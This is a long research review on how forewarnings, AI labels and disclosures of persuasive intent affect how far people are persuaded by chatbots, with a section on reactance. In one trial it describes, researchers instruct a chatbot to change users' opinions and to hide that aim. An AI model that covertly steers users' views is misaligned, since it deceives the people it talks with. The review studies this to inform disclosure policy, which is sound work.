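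This doesn't fit easily with a simple account of counterarguing. The results on importance also seem to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which warnings helped most when people cared, but the two may involve different kinds of caring. A student might have no settled opinion about a new exam but pay close attention once she learns that she will have to sit it, while someone with a long-held conviction may already have her objections ready. The finding about irritation is weaker than those about warnings and delay, because the researchers randomly assigned warnings and delay but only measured irritation, and people can become irritated with a message because they find it unconvincing.

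### Agreeing before the message arrives

Wood and Quinn's other meta-analysis found that when researchers asked for people's opinions between the warning and the message, warned people had usually moved towards the position they were about to hear. The average shift in 20 comparisons was 0.37 standard deviations.

The psychologists William McGuire and Susan Millman had proposed an explanation in 1965. Someone who expects to lose an argument fears the embarrassment of looking gullible, even if only to herself. If she moves towards the speaker's view beforehand, she can tell herself that she more or less agreed all along. She can do this without being aware of it, and awareness would probably keep it from comforting her.

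The pattern of results fits this explanation fairly well:

| Condition | Shift before the message | Contrasting condition | Shift before the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert speaker | 0.71 | Speaker is a peer | −0.04 |
| Earlier audiences found the message persuasive | 0.88 | Only the experimenter called it persuasive | 0.34 |
| Warning gives intent, topic and position | 0.42 | Warning gives topic and position only | 0.22 |
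| Message still to come | 0.37 | Message cancelled | 0.08 |
| Less involving topic | 0.07 | Involving topic | −0.31 |

When people had most reason to expect that a message would persuade them, they moved toward the speaker's position before hearing it. Distraction did not prevent this shift, so it seems to take little thought. On topics with immediate consequences for them, people moved away from the speaker's position instead, presumably because they had started to counterargue.

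Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people move to the middle of the scale to look reasonable to others. But people could do that without knowing which side the speaker would take, and warnings that gave only the topic produced no reliable shift. People also shifted in private questionnaires, where they had nobody to impress. The desire to look reasonable may still matter before a live discussion. In two experiments, people who expected to discuss an unimportant topic with someone who disagreed moved by 0.87, compared with 0.29 among those who expected to answer privately.

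Early agreement could be rational. If a listener expects that an expert's speech will leave her 60 percent sure of a claim, and she trusts her own reactions, she should be 60 percent sure already. She should also keep that opinion if the speech is cancelled, because the expert's view is still equally good evidence. In most of these experiments, however, people moved back towards their old opinion after the message was cancelled. Two studies also included people who knew about a message but never expected to hear it, and these people hardly changed their opinions.

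In two experiments by Glen Hass and Robert Mann, opinions shifted by 1.01 and 1.16 when the message was still to come, and by 0.49 and 0.57 after it was cancelled. About half of the shift therefore seemed to remain after a cancellation, although the groups were too small to be sure that any did. The self-image explanation is also inferred from patterns in people's opinions, since the studies rarely measured whether anyone felt gullible. And the experiments with expert speakers tended to be the ones that also described the message as highly persuasive and dealt with factual questions, so it is hard to tell which of these features caused the shift.

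The claim that persuasive AI defeats itself requires people to become more resistant when they learn of a persuader's power. In these experiments, a reputation for persuasive power did not have that effect. The closest they came to testing it was telling people that earlier audiences had found a message persuasive, which produced the largest early agreement. After the message, warnings that described it as highly persuasive did not protect people significantly more than other warnings.

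The early agreement seems short-lived. McGuire and Millman found a small shift before the message (0.24, not reliably different from zero), but after it, warned and unwarned people held the same opinions on average. The shift would matter mainly if people had to vote, sign or buy something between the warning and the message.

### Choices for anyone designing a warning

Warnings of intent and warnings of position performed about equally well after the message, so a designer can choose between them for practical reasons. Naming the position lets people prepare, but the designer has to know what the persuader will argue, which is easy for a scheduled speech and much harder for an open-ended conversation. A warning of intent can be used for both. Adding that the persuader is formidable seems to have no benefit and may encourage people to give in early.

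Warning people a few minutes before a message, rather than immediately before it, seems to increase resistance only when they care about the topic. Across all the studies that measured opinions before the message, a delay of up to ten minutes between the warning and the message did not increase resistance. But in three experiments on topics that affected the participants, including Freedman and Sears's, people who waited 2 to 10 minutes resisted more than those who heard the message immediately, by 0.34 standard deviations. This may be because people who care about the topic use the delay to think.

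One of Wood and Quinn's averages could mislead a designer. It shows that warnings had almost no effect (0.05) when researchers combined a delay with a brief distraction. Nearly three-quarters of its weight comes from Freedman and Sears, whose comparison group had heard no message. In that experiment, a result near zero means that the message failed to persuade warned people, whereas in the other two it would mean that the warning had failed. Because the average mixes these opposite meanings, it is poor evidence that a short questionnaire undoes a warning. The three experiments with unrelated tasks are better evidence, and they suggest putting the warning where people can think about it, rather than among other things that demand their attention.

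Involvement is the hardest condition for a designer to control. A designer could write a warning that explains how the issue will affect the reader, but can't honestly make a distant issue seem urgent. Warnings therefore do least for people with little at stake, who may also be the least likely to check what they are told. In a 1968 experiment by Robert Apsler and David Sears, a warning followed by a distraction and a delay made students *more* persuadable about a university policy that would not affect them, by 1.13 standard deviations. This is a single result from 40 people, but it is a reason to test a warning on indifferent people before relying on it.

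Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning could also urge people to think carefully about the issue. In the three studies where participants wrote down their thoughts before the message, the average effect was −0.64, compared with −0.38 without this task. The difference was not statistically significant, and the averages are hard to compare because two of the three studies used a comparison group that had heard no message. The meta-analyses excluded a different method, giving people refutations in advance.

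A designer also has to decide whether more resistance is good. All the main results concern messages that contradicted what people believed, and Wood and Quinn interpret the resistance as biased thinking that defends existing opinions. They found no sign that the effect of a warning depended on how strong the message's arguments were. If warned people were weighing arguments more carefully, the warning should have weakened the effect of strong arguments less than that of weak ones. The analysis compared whole studies, so it could easily have missed such a difference. But if a warning makes people resist good and bad arguments equally, it will protect their mistaken beliefs as well as their correct ones.

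### One warning and one message

Most of these experiments are small, and they used speeches, recordings or written texts, which couldn't respond when someone thought of a good objection. A chatbot can ask for the objection and answer it, so a warned person's preparation may help less against a chatbot than it did against a recorded speaker.

The results also cover only a short time. One study in the second meta-analysis, by Dean in 1974, measured attitudes again after two weeks, but Wood and Quinn left that measurement out because no other study had a usable one. Their averages therefore can't show whether a warned person stays resistant after forgetting the warning. They suggest that warnings which make people work through an issue might protect them more than once, but their results don't establish this.

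People may stop reading repeated warnings if most are false alarms. Suppose a service shows the same notice before every conversation, but its AI tries to persuade the user in only 5 of every 100. A user who already expects a 5 percent chance of persuasion learns nothing from the notice and has little reason to prepare objections 100 times. If the notice appeared before only 10 of the 100 conversations, including all 5 persuasive ones, the chance of persuasion after a notice would be 50 percent, and the notice would be worth her attention. An experiment on repeated warnings would therefore need to vary the share that are false alarms as well as the number people see.

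## Comparing AI labels with disclosures of purpose

In the classic forewarning experiments, researchers told people what a speaker would argue, or that he wanted to change their minds. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply to chatbots on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. Under this rule, providers don't have to tell users what the chatbot will argue or that it is meant to change their minds.

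An *identity label* says only that the speaker or author is an AI. An *intent disclosure* says that the AI is trying to persuade, and may include its position and instructions. An identity label should be enough to make people discount a chatbot's arguments if they distrust arguments from machines. But if they distrust anyone who is trying to persuade them, the label will work only if they assume that an AI is trying to do so, and many people seem to assume it isn't.

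### Labels that say only "AI"

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but only some readers were told that the author was an expert AI model. Others were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than among those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80).

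Among readers who saw no label, 39 percent thought a person had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label therefore greatly changed readers' beliefs about the author, but it didn't measurably change their response to the argument.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for conversations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. The researchers told some people it was an AI and others it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. However, the "expert" description only implied a human. In comments afterwards, 45 percent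 of that group wrote as if they had talked to a person, while 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Other experiments did find effects, but in opposite directions. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed their partner was either an AI or another participant, but it was always a language model arguing against their initial view. People argued less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they were persuaded more. Pilot studies suggested that this was because people saw an AI as harder to persuade. Many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. People who see no point in objecting may never think of the objections that would have kept them from changing their minds.

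*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. The 554 participants, in Britain and the United States, had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued against the theory for three rounds, except in a control group that talked about the fire service. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew that their partner was an AI, and by about 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

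Part of this gap may come from selection. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting. But selection probably can't explain the whole gap. About 180 people stayed in the human-label group, so the 87 would have had to become roughly 5 points *more* confident in their theories to bring the group's average fall down to 7 points.

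In an experiment in China, 433 people rated eight health posts, half of them accurate and half false. Some posts carried a red notice that the content had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but raised the credibility of the false ones. If this result holds up, labels could make people worse at telling truth from falsehood. But eight posts are a small sample, and the effect may depend on something particular to them.

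### How the label results can conflict

The studies differ in what they compare the AI with. Gallegos and colleagues included a group without a label, the relevant comparison for a labelling law. Tomaino, Boissin and colleagues, and Ballot and colleagues all compared a known AI with a supposed human, so their results depend on how they described that human. An anonymous fellow participant is easy to argue with, while a trainee practising difficult conversations may seem unusually impartial. Participants in the COVID-19 study did rate the supposed humans as more neutral than the AI.

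Knowing that a speaker is an AI may also make people argue back less, which would help it persuade them, and think it less neutral, which would hurt. If the two effects are equally large, they cancel out and an experiment finds no difference. The balance may depend on the topic, since people may care much more about neutrality when discussing their health than when chatting about exercise. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour across 121 experiments with 53,977 people. This result is compatible with cancelling effects, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions.

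The Chinese study measured credibility rather than changes of opinion, and a less credible source isn't always less persuasive. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much.

Labels seem to have a larger effect when the content is an image. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This response is reasonable because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody photographed the street. A viewer who learns that an AI made the image loses most of her reason to believe the flood happened. An argument for a tax doesn't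 depend on its author in the same way. If its facts are right and it leaves out nothing important, it is equally good whether a machine or a person wrote it.

Studies that record people's guesses about whether their partner is an AI are harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates in which people who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to change their minds. Nobody randomly assigned those beliefs, so some people may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were so good.

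### The same chatbot with a label or a disclosure

These experiments differ in many ways, so the best evidence comes from a trial that tested both kinds of notice on the same chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each person rated one of 60 policy positions, talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the position again. The researchers chose positions on which an earlier chatbot had been fairly persuasive, so that there would be an effect for the notices to reduce.

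The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was its goal. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

- **No notice** (509 people). Participants saw an ordinary chat window.
- **Identity label** (494 people). A card before the chat showed the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and explained that the partner was a chatbot and not a person. Participants had to stay on the card for at least 10 seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
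- **Intent disclosure** (497 people). The same card added that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion, which position it would argue for, how it would do so, and that it was not supposed to admit any of this. The card also quoted the instructions.

The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments.

| | No notice | Identity label | Intent disclosure |
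|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Remembered seeing the notice | 29.5% (falsely) | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the identity label. The identity label made no detectable difference.

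"No detectable difference" is often a weak finding, because a study that is too small will usually miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an *equivalence test*, which can show that an effect is small. Before collecting data, they chose to treat any difference between −3.7 and +3.7 points as practically equivalent to zero. The label passes the test only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range, which means the data rule out both a reduction and an increase of 3.7 points or more. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label passed.

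The choice of range matters because a reduction of 3.7 points would have been 29 percent of the persuasion in the group without a notice, and a regulator might well care about a reduction that large. But the actual interval is narrower than the range and makes a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16 percent, unlikely.

The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. Almost everyone who wasn't shown a label still realised they were talking to an AI, and nearly a third of them falsely remembered seeing a label. The trial therefore can't show how people would react if they discovered that a partner they had taken for human was an AI. Gallegos and colleagues come closer to testing that, since many of their readers learned something from the label, but they used single written messages rather than conversations.

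About a fifth of the people in the intent-disclosure group didn't remember the disclosure. If it worked only on those who did, its effect on them was about 8.6 points, or roughly two-thirds of the usual persuasive effect. This is an upper estimate, because a disclosure may influence people who later forget it.

The disclosure also hurt the campaign behind the chatbot. People who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point each on 7-point scales. They rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments, though they weren't significantly angrier.

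Very few people refused the conversation. Ten left after seeing the intent disclosure and before the chat began, compared with five after seeing the identity label. Those who stayed wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 versus 3.0). This is weak evidence about refusal, since participants were paid and had to complete two rounds before they could move on. But it does show that people can know what a chatbot is trying to do, keep talking to it, and discount what it tells them.

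### Warnings about motives and accusations of bias

A general warning about AI may work about as well as an intent disclosure, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal the chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans that tested such a warning. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives other than giving accurate information, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

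In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with 1,216 people. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, narrowly missing statistical significance. For another group, the warning also stated which answer the AI was instructed to promote, and it reduced persuasion by 3.5 points.

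Naming the AI's position therefore had no detectable benefit. Similarly, in the older experiments, warnings of intent and warnings of position worked about equally well. But each of the new study's two estimates could easily be off by 3 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a useful improvement.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1 percent (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). This figure is less solid than the interval suggests, because it depends heavily on how one combines the topics. When they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points. That would be a reduction of only a quarter, though this isn't a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the topics differently.

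The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from a 2.4-point fall to a 0.7-point rise. Orchinik and Rand did not run an equivalence test, but a large loss of trust looks unlikely.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more hostile message. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to correct the belief over three rounds, with instructions to stay truthful. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version, which added political donations and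 statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger message prevented 28 percent of the correction (95% confidence interval 16 to 40). Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who gave it up completely dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Those who read the stronger message wrote more in the chat and argued more. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, which suggests they might later refuse to engage.

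Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The same model can't be biased against both parties overall, but the messages made it less persuasive to both groups, with no significant difference between them. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only facts about Altman, but chose different ones for each party. An accusation of bias can therefore make people discount a chatbot even if a fuller account would not justify doing so.

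Another group read a neutral caution that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the caution made almost no difference (0.03 points on the 0 to 4 scale).

| What people learned before the conversation | Study | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Their partner is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detectable |
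| AI may be biased despite efforts at balance | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| This AI's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, plus its chief executive's political ties | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| AI can have motives, and people can prompt it to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| This AI has instructions to persuade you, and to hide it | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About 50% |

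People in these trials reacted to notices about the system's motive or which side it was on, but ignored notices about what it was or how it might go wrong. Similarly, shop customers became more suspicious after a reminder of persuaders' motives, but not after a reminder of their tactics. For AI, this contrast is still only a hypothesis, because the trials differed in their models, topics and countries. The cleanest comparison is between the identity label and the intent disclosure, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested side by side.

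### What a halved effect means

In these trials, people who knew what a persuasive AI was doing discounted its arguments, but far from completely. People who had read that a chatbot had been told to change their opinion and to hide this still moved 6.3 points towards its position after a short conversation. Halving a conversation's effect doubles a campaign's cost per persuaded voter, so if the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for their unpaid adverts fell by half, the cost would rise from $74 to about $147. That would be a serious disadvantage, but campaigns could still persuade people.

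We also can't tell from the 6.3-point average alone whether everyone discounted the chatbot by half, or half the audience ignored it while the other half listened as usual. The difference matters to a persuader who can talk to people repeatedly, because more conversations won't help with people who have stopped listening.

The percentages are also rough because none of the three trials included a group that heard no argument, so some of the measured persuasion might have happened anyway. Suppose 2 of the 12.6 points in the British trial were this kind of drift. The chatbot's real effect would then be 10.6 points without a notice and 4.3 points with the disclosure, a reduction of 59 percent instead of 50. Drift is especially likely in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, where the AI nearly always argued against people's starting position. Someone who first gives an unusually extreme answer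 tends to give a milder one the second time, which counts as persuasion. Drift doesn't affect the difference in points between warned and unwarned people, because it occurs in both groups.

None of this shows whether the remaining 6.3 points are too many or too few. As with any persuader, the right amount depends on how much more often the chatbot can make a convincing case for a good policy than for a bad one, which the trials did not measure.

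Researchers would need to test disclosures on questions with known answers, which most political questions lack. They could have the chatbot argue for the true answer in half of the conversations and a false one in the other half, and they could disclose its purpose to a random half of the participants in each group. If disclosure helps people reason, it should reduce persuasion towards false answers more than persuasion towards true ones.

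### When the persuader is right

In the British trial, an automated fact-check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate. The disclosure therefore made people discount mostly accurate claims. They may have been right to, since accurate claims can still be one-sided, but they may also have missed useful information. For anyone who accepts the economists' consensus, the loss is clearer in the American study of economic beliefs, because people who read the accusations of bias kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

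Whether a disclosure does more good than harm depends partly on how often persuasion would otherwise mislead people. If 80 of every 100 persuasive conversations move someone 12 points closer to the truth and the other 20 move someone 12 points further away, the average gain is 7.2 points. A disclosure that halves every effect reduces the gain to 3.6 points, while one that halves only the misleading effects raises it to 8.4. If most of the persuasion is misleading, even a disclosure that halves every effect helps.

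Persuaders could also use accusations of bias. A politician who expects chatbots to correct a false claim could tell supporters in advance that the chatbots are biased against their party. The American results suggest that this would make the correction less effective, even if the accusation were unfair.

### What the trials leave out of a disclosure law

EU law already goes beyond identity labels for political advertising. Regulation 2024/900 requires political adverts to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the advertiser uses personal data to target or deliver an advert, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. A campaign's chatbot could therefore satisfy Article 50 of the AI Act by identifying itself as an AI, without disclosing that it was instructed to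 change the user's mind.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the reasoning behind the advertising rules to chatbots. Their trial supports the general idea, but the card revealed more than the chatbot's purpose. It also disclosed the chatbot's position, method and instructions, including an instruction to conceal its purpose. Disclosing that instruction may account for much of the chatbot's lost influence, because concealment suggests bad faith. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so its chatbot might lose less influence. Researchers would need to compare a plain statement of purpose with the full card to find out.

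A real disclosure would also get less attention. Participants in the trial had to keep the card on their screen for 10 seconds, whereas most people click past notices as quickly as they can. They also saw it only once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect may weaken as people get used to it. But the trial required everyone to talk, so it could not count people who would have closed the window after reading a disclosure. A disclosure law might therefore reduce persuasion by less than half among people who stay, but also lead some people not to start the conversation.

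Persuaders can adapt too. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment tried harder to sway people when they knew about the disclosure, whereas the chatbot in the trial argued the same way whatever notice people had seen.

An operator can also lie in an intent disclosure, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If only some operators comply, the rule could even help those who don't. Suppose 20 of every 100 chatbots are built to persuade their users, and 15 of the 20 disclose it. Of the 85 chatbots without a notice, only 5 are persuaders, so a user who meets one of the 85 can reasonably lower her suspicion from 20 percent to about 6 percent. She will be right about most of them, but she will also be less guarded with the five whose operators broke the rule.

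## Telling reasoned discounting from reactance

When people in the British trial learned that a chatbot had instructions to change their minds, it changed their views about half as much. They may have reasoned that a persuader leaves out inconvenient facts, and given its claims less weight. Or they may have resented the attempt to influence them and resisted it. Both reactions reduce persuasion, but only the first should depend on how reliable the chatbot is.

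Suppose a doctor tells a smoker, "You must stop at once, and use these patches." If he learns that the patches' maker pays her, he has a reason to doubt that they are the best choice. If her tone annoys him so much that he lights a cigarette, he has no new evidence about smoking or patches. This second response is reactance, which can make people reject good arguments as readily as bad ones, so resistance alone doesn't show that someone is being rational.

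*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes three motives for resisting: a threat to freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. Only concern about deception is a judgement about the source. Someone who is merely reluctant to change may trust the speaker completely and still keep an old opinion out of habit.

Moving away from the speaker's position does not prove reactance either, because an ideal listener also becomes more doubtful when a usually convincing persuader fails to convince her.

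### From a threatened freedom to resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. In this theory, a freedom is something a person believes she can do, feel or think. A student may believe, for example, that she can decide how much to drink. A poster saying "You must stop drinking" threatens that freedom and arouses reactance, which leads her to try to restore the freedom. Her reactance will be stronger if the freedom matters more to her or the threat seems larger.

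She can do this directly, by having a drink. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, also lists indirect ways, such as liking alcohol more, spending time with people who drink, disparaging whoever made the poster, or smoking instead. Walking away from a pushy chatbot could serve the same purpose. Reactance might therefore lead people to refuse, but for a different reason than the self-defeat argument gives. They would be reacting to pressure, and a highly persuasive system need not apply much pressure.

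Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, describe experiments in which people imagined that someone had stopped them from viewing a flat they might want to rent. Their heart rate rose immediately when the restriction seemed inappropriate, but only after a delay when they had been given reasons for it. So a person can think about a restriction first and become agitated afterwards, and evidence of thinking doesn't rule out reactance.

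### Measuring anger and negative thoughts together

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, and many cited it as the cause whenever a message failed. That reasoning is circular, and a message can also fail for lack of good arguments.

In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested a direct measure of reactance in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. Participants read a message that threatened their freedom either strongly or weakly. They rated how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated it made them, and wrote down their thoughts while reading it. Raters classified the relevant thoughts as supportive, neutral or negative.

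Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of how a threat changes attitudes. In the first two, reactance consists only of negative thoughts or only of anger. In the third, it consists of both, each with its own effect. In the fourth, the *intertwined model*, the two are so mixed that their effects can't be separated. This model fitted the data best in both experiments, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants also supported it.

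Later work estimates how strong these reactions are. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies and found that threatening language such as "you must" raised anger (a correlation of 0.21, or about 0.43 standard deviations) and negative thoughts (0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations). People who were angrier or had more negative thoughts were also less persuaded, but the correlations were modest (−0.23 and −0.18), and an unconvincing message can itself cause anger. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 health studies, whose results generally fit the theory but varied considerably.

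A person can also be angry and critical without feeling a threat to her freedom. Reynolds-Tylus gives bad grammar and a poor font as possible causes. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, which builds on an earlier experiment by Kim, Levine and Allen, found that poor arguments and personal insults produced the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts as threats to freedom. Someone who is irritated by a bad argument and rejects it because it is bad may therefore get a high reactance score.

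Researchers try to solve this by also asking people whether they felt a threat. Steindl and colleagues report that Dillard and Shen asked whether the message threatened people's freedom to choose, or tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them, or pressure them. But someone who says that a message tried to manipulate her may be right, so with a persuasive chatbot, her answer could reflect either reactance or accurate persuasion knowledge.

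### How often messages backfire

Reactance would support the self-defeat argument most if persuasion regularly pushed people the opposite way, but this effect, which researchers call *backfire*, *backlash* or a *boomerang*, seems to be uncommon.

Messages about climate change are a useful test because some researchers expected them to backfire. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart found in 2021 that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change caused reactance, mainly among Republicans. They warned that such messages might harden opposition, but did not report whether attitudes had changed. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (2022), Rode, Dent and Ditto combined 20 American experiments, with 19,200 participants, that did measure attitudes.

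| Group | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 |

The messages had little effect on anyone, but on average they did not backfire among conservatives. The predicted effect in a new study of conservatives ranges from −0.06 to 0.19, so a slight backfire remains possible in some settings. The difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant, though 20 experiments may have been too few to detect a small one.

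These results are compatible with irritation. If a message's information moves someone 3 points towards its position and its tone moves her 1 point back, she still ends up 2 points closer. Rode and colleagues call this resistance rather than backfire.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also found no backlash in three large survey experiments, even under conditions that theory suggested would favour it. People may rarely care much about the issues researchers choose, so Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against positions that mattered deeply to each participant. According to Wippell's *What Drives Polarization*, they concluded that how people argue matters as well as what they argue about.

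The experiment with insults supports the same conclusion. Poor arguments and threats to freedom made people resist persuasion, while personal insults moved their views away from the position being argued. Hostility may therefore cause backfire more often than disagreement does, and an operator can easily tell a chatbot to be polite.

A message can still persuade people on average when one group reacts badly to it, so a persuader who cares about a particular group can't rely on the average. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* found that messages against the terrorist group reduced support for it overall, but not among the people they were meant to reach.

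### Lowering reactance without hiding anything

If pressure causes reactance, a persuader can reduce the pressure while staying open about their purpose. The best-known method is to add "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. In Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies and more than 22,000 people, these words roughly doubled the chance that people would agree, according to PsyBlog's summary, *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*.

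That figure now looks much too optimistic. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the method using 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, but in the seven experiments with a low risk of bias it was only 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The paper also estimated that only about 6 percent of such experiments should produce a statistically significant result, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance alone. The effect was larger face to face than in other settings, which is another reason not to expect much from a chatbot that uses the phrase. Many of the experiments also involved small requests, such as asking for coins for the bus, rather than changes of opinion.

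Similar wording at the end of health and environmental messages has had mixed results. In the studies that Reynolds-Tylus reviews, telling students "You are free to decide for yourself" made a message about exercise seem less threatening. In a study of recycling, such a postscript helped only when the message was forceful, and in radio adverts about organ donation it did not help. The radio postscript may have failed because it had fewer than ten words, compared with more than 50 in the earlier studies.

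Offering a real choice looks more promising, although fewer studies have tested it. Students felt less threatened when a message about skin cancer recommended either sunscreen or protective clothing than when it recommended only sunscreen. In another experiment, people reacted better when they could choose among five ways to save energy or water than when they were told to do all five. A persuader gives up little by offering a choice if every option suits its aims.

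Explaining a decision may also reduce reactance. *Don’t touch that dial* tested smart thermostats that change people's settings. When the system justified the change, average anger was 1.49 rather than 1.77, and negative thoughts were 2.44 rather than 2.83. Changing a thermostat is very different from making a political argument, but the experiment shows that an automated system can be more open and cause less reactance.

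People therefore won't necessarily refuse to talk to a known persuader. In the campaign-outreach experiment, an intention to persuade made people feel more threatened but barely changed their stated willingness to talk. But courtesy shouldn't weaken reasoned discounting. Any persuader can easily say "you are free to disagree", whether or not its facts are right, so a rational listener learns almost nothing from the phrase about how far to trust the persuader.

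### Anger and counterarguing in the British trial

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both anger and counterarguing, so their trial gives some indication of why the intent disclosure worked. The table compares people who saw the disclosure with people who saw only the identity label, with all measures on 7-point scales.

| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
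| Awareness of the persuasion | +0.71 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.49 |
| "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" | +0.62 | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Counterarguing | +0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Anger | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.27 | 0.11 |

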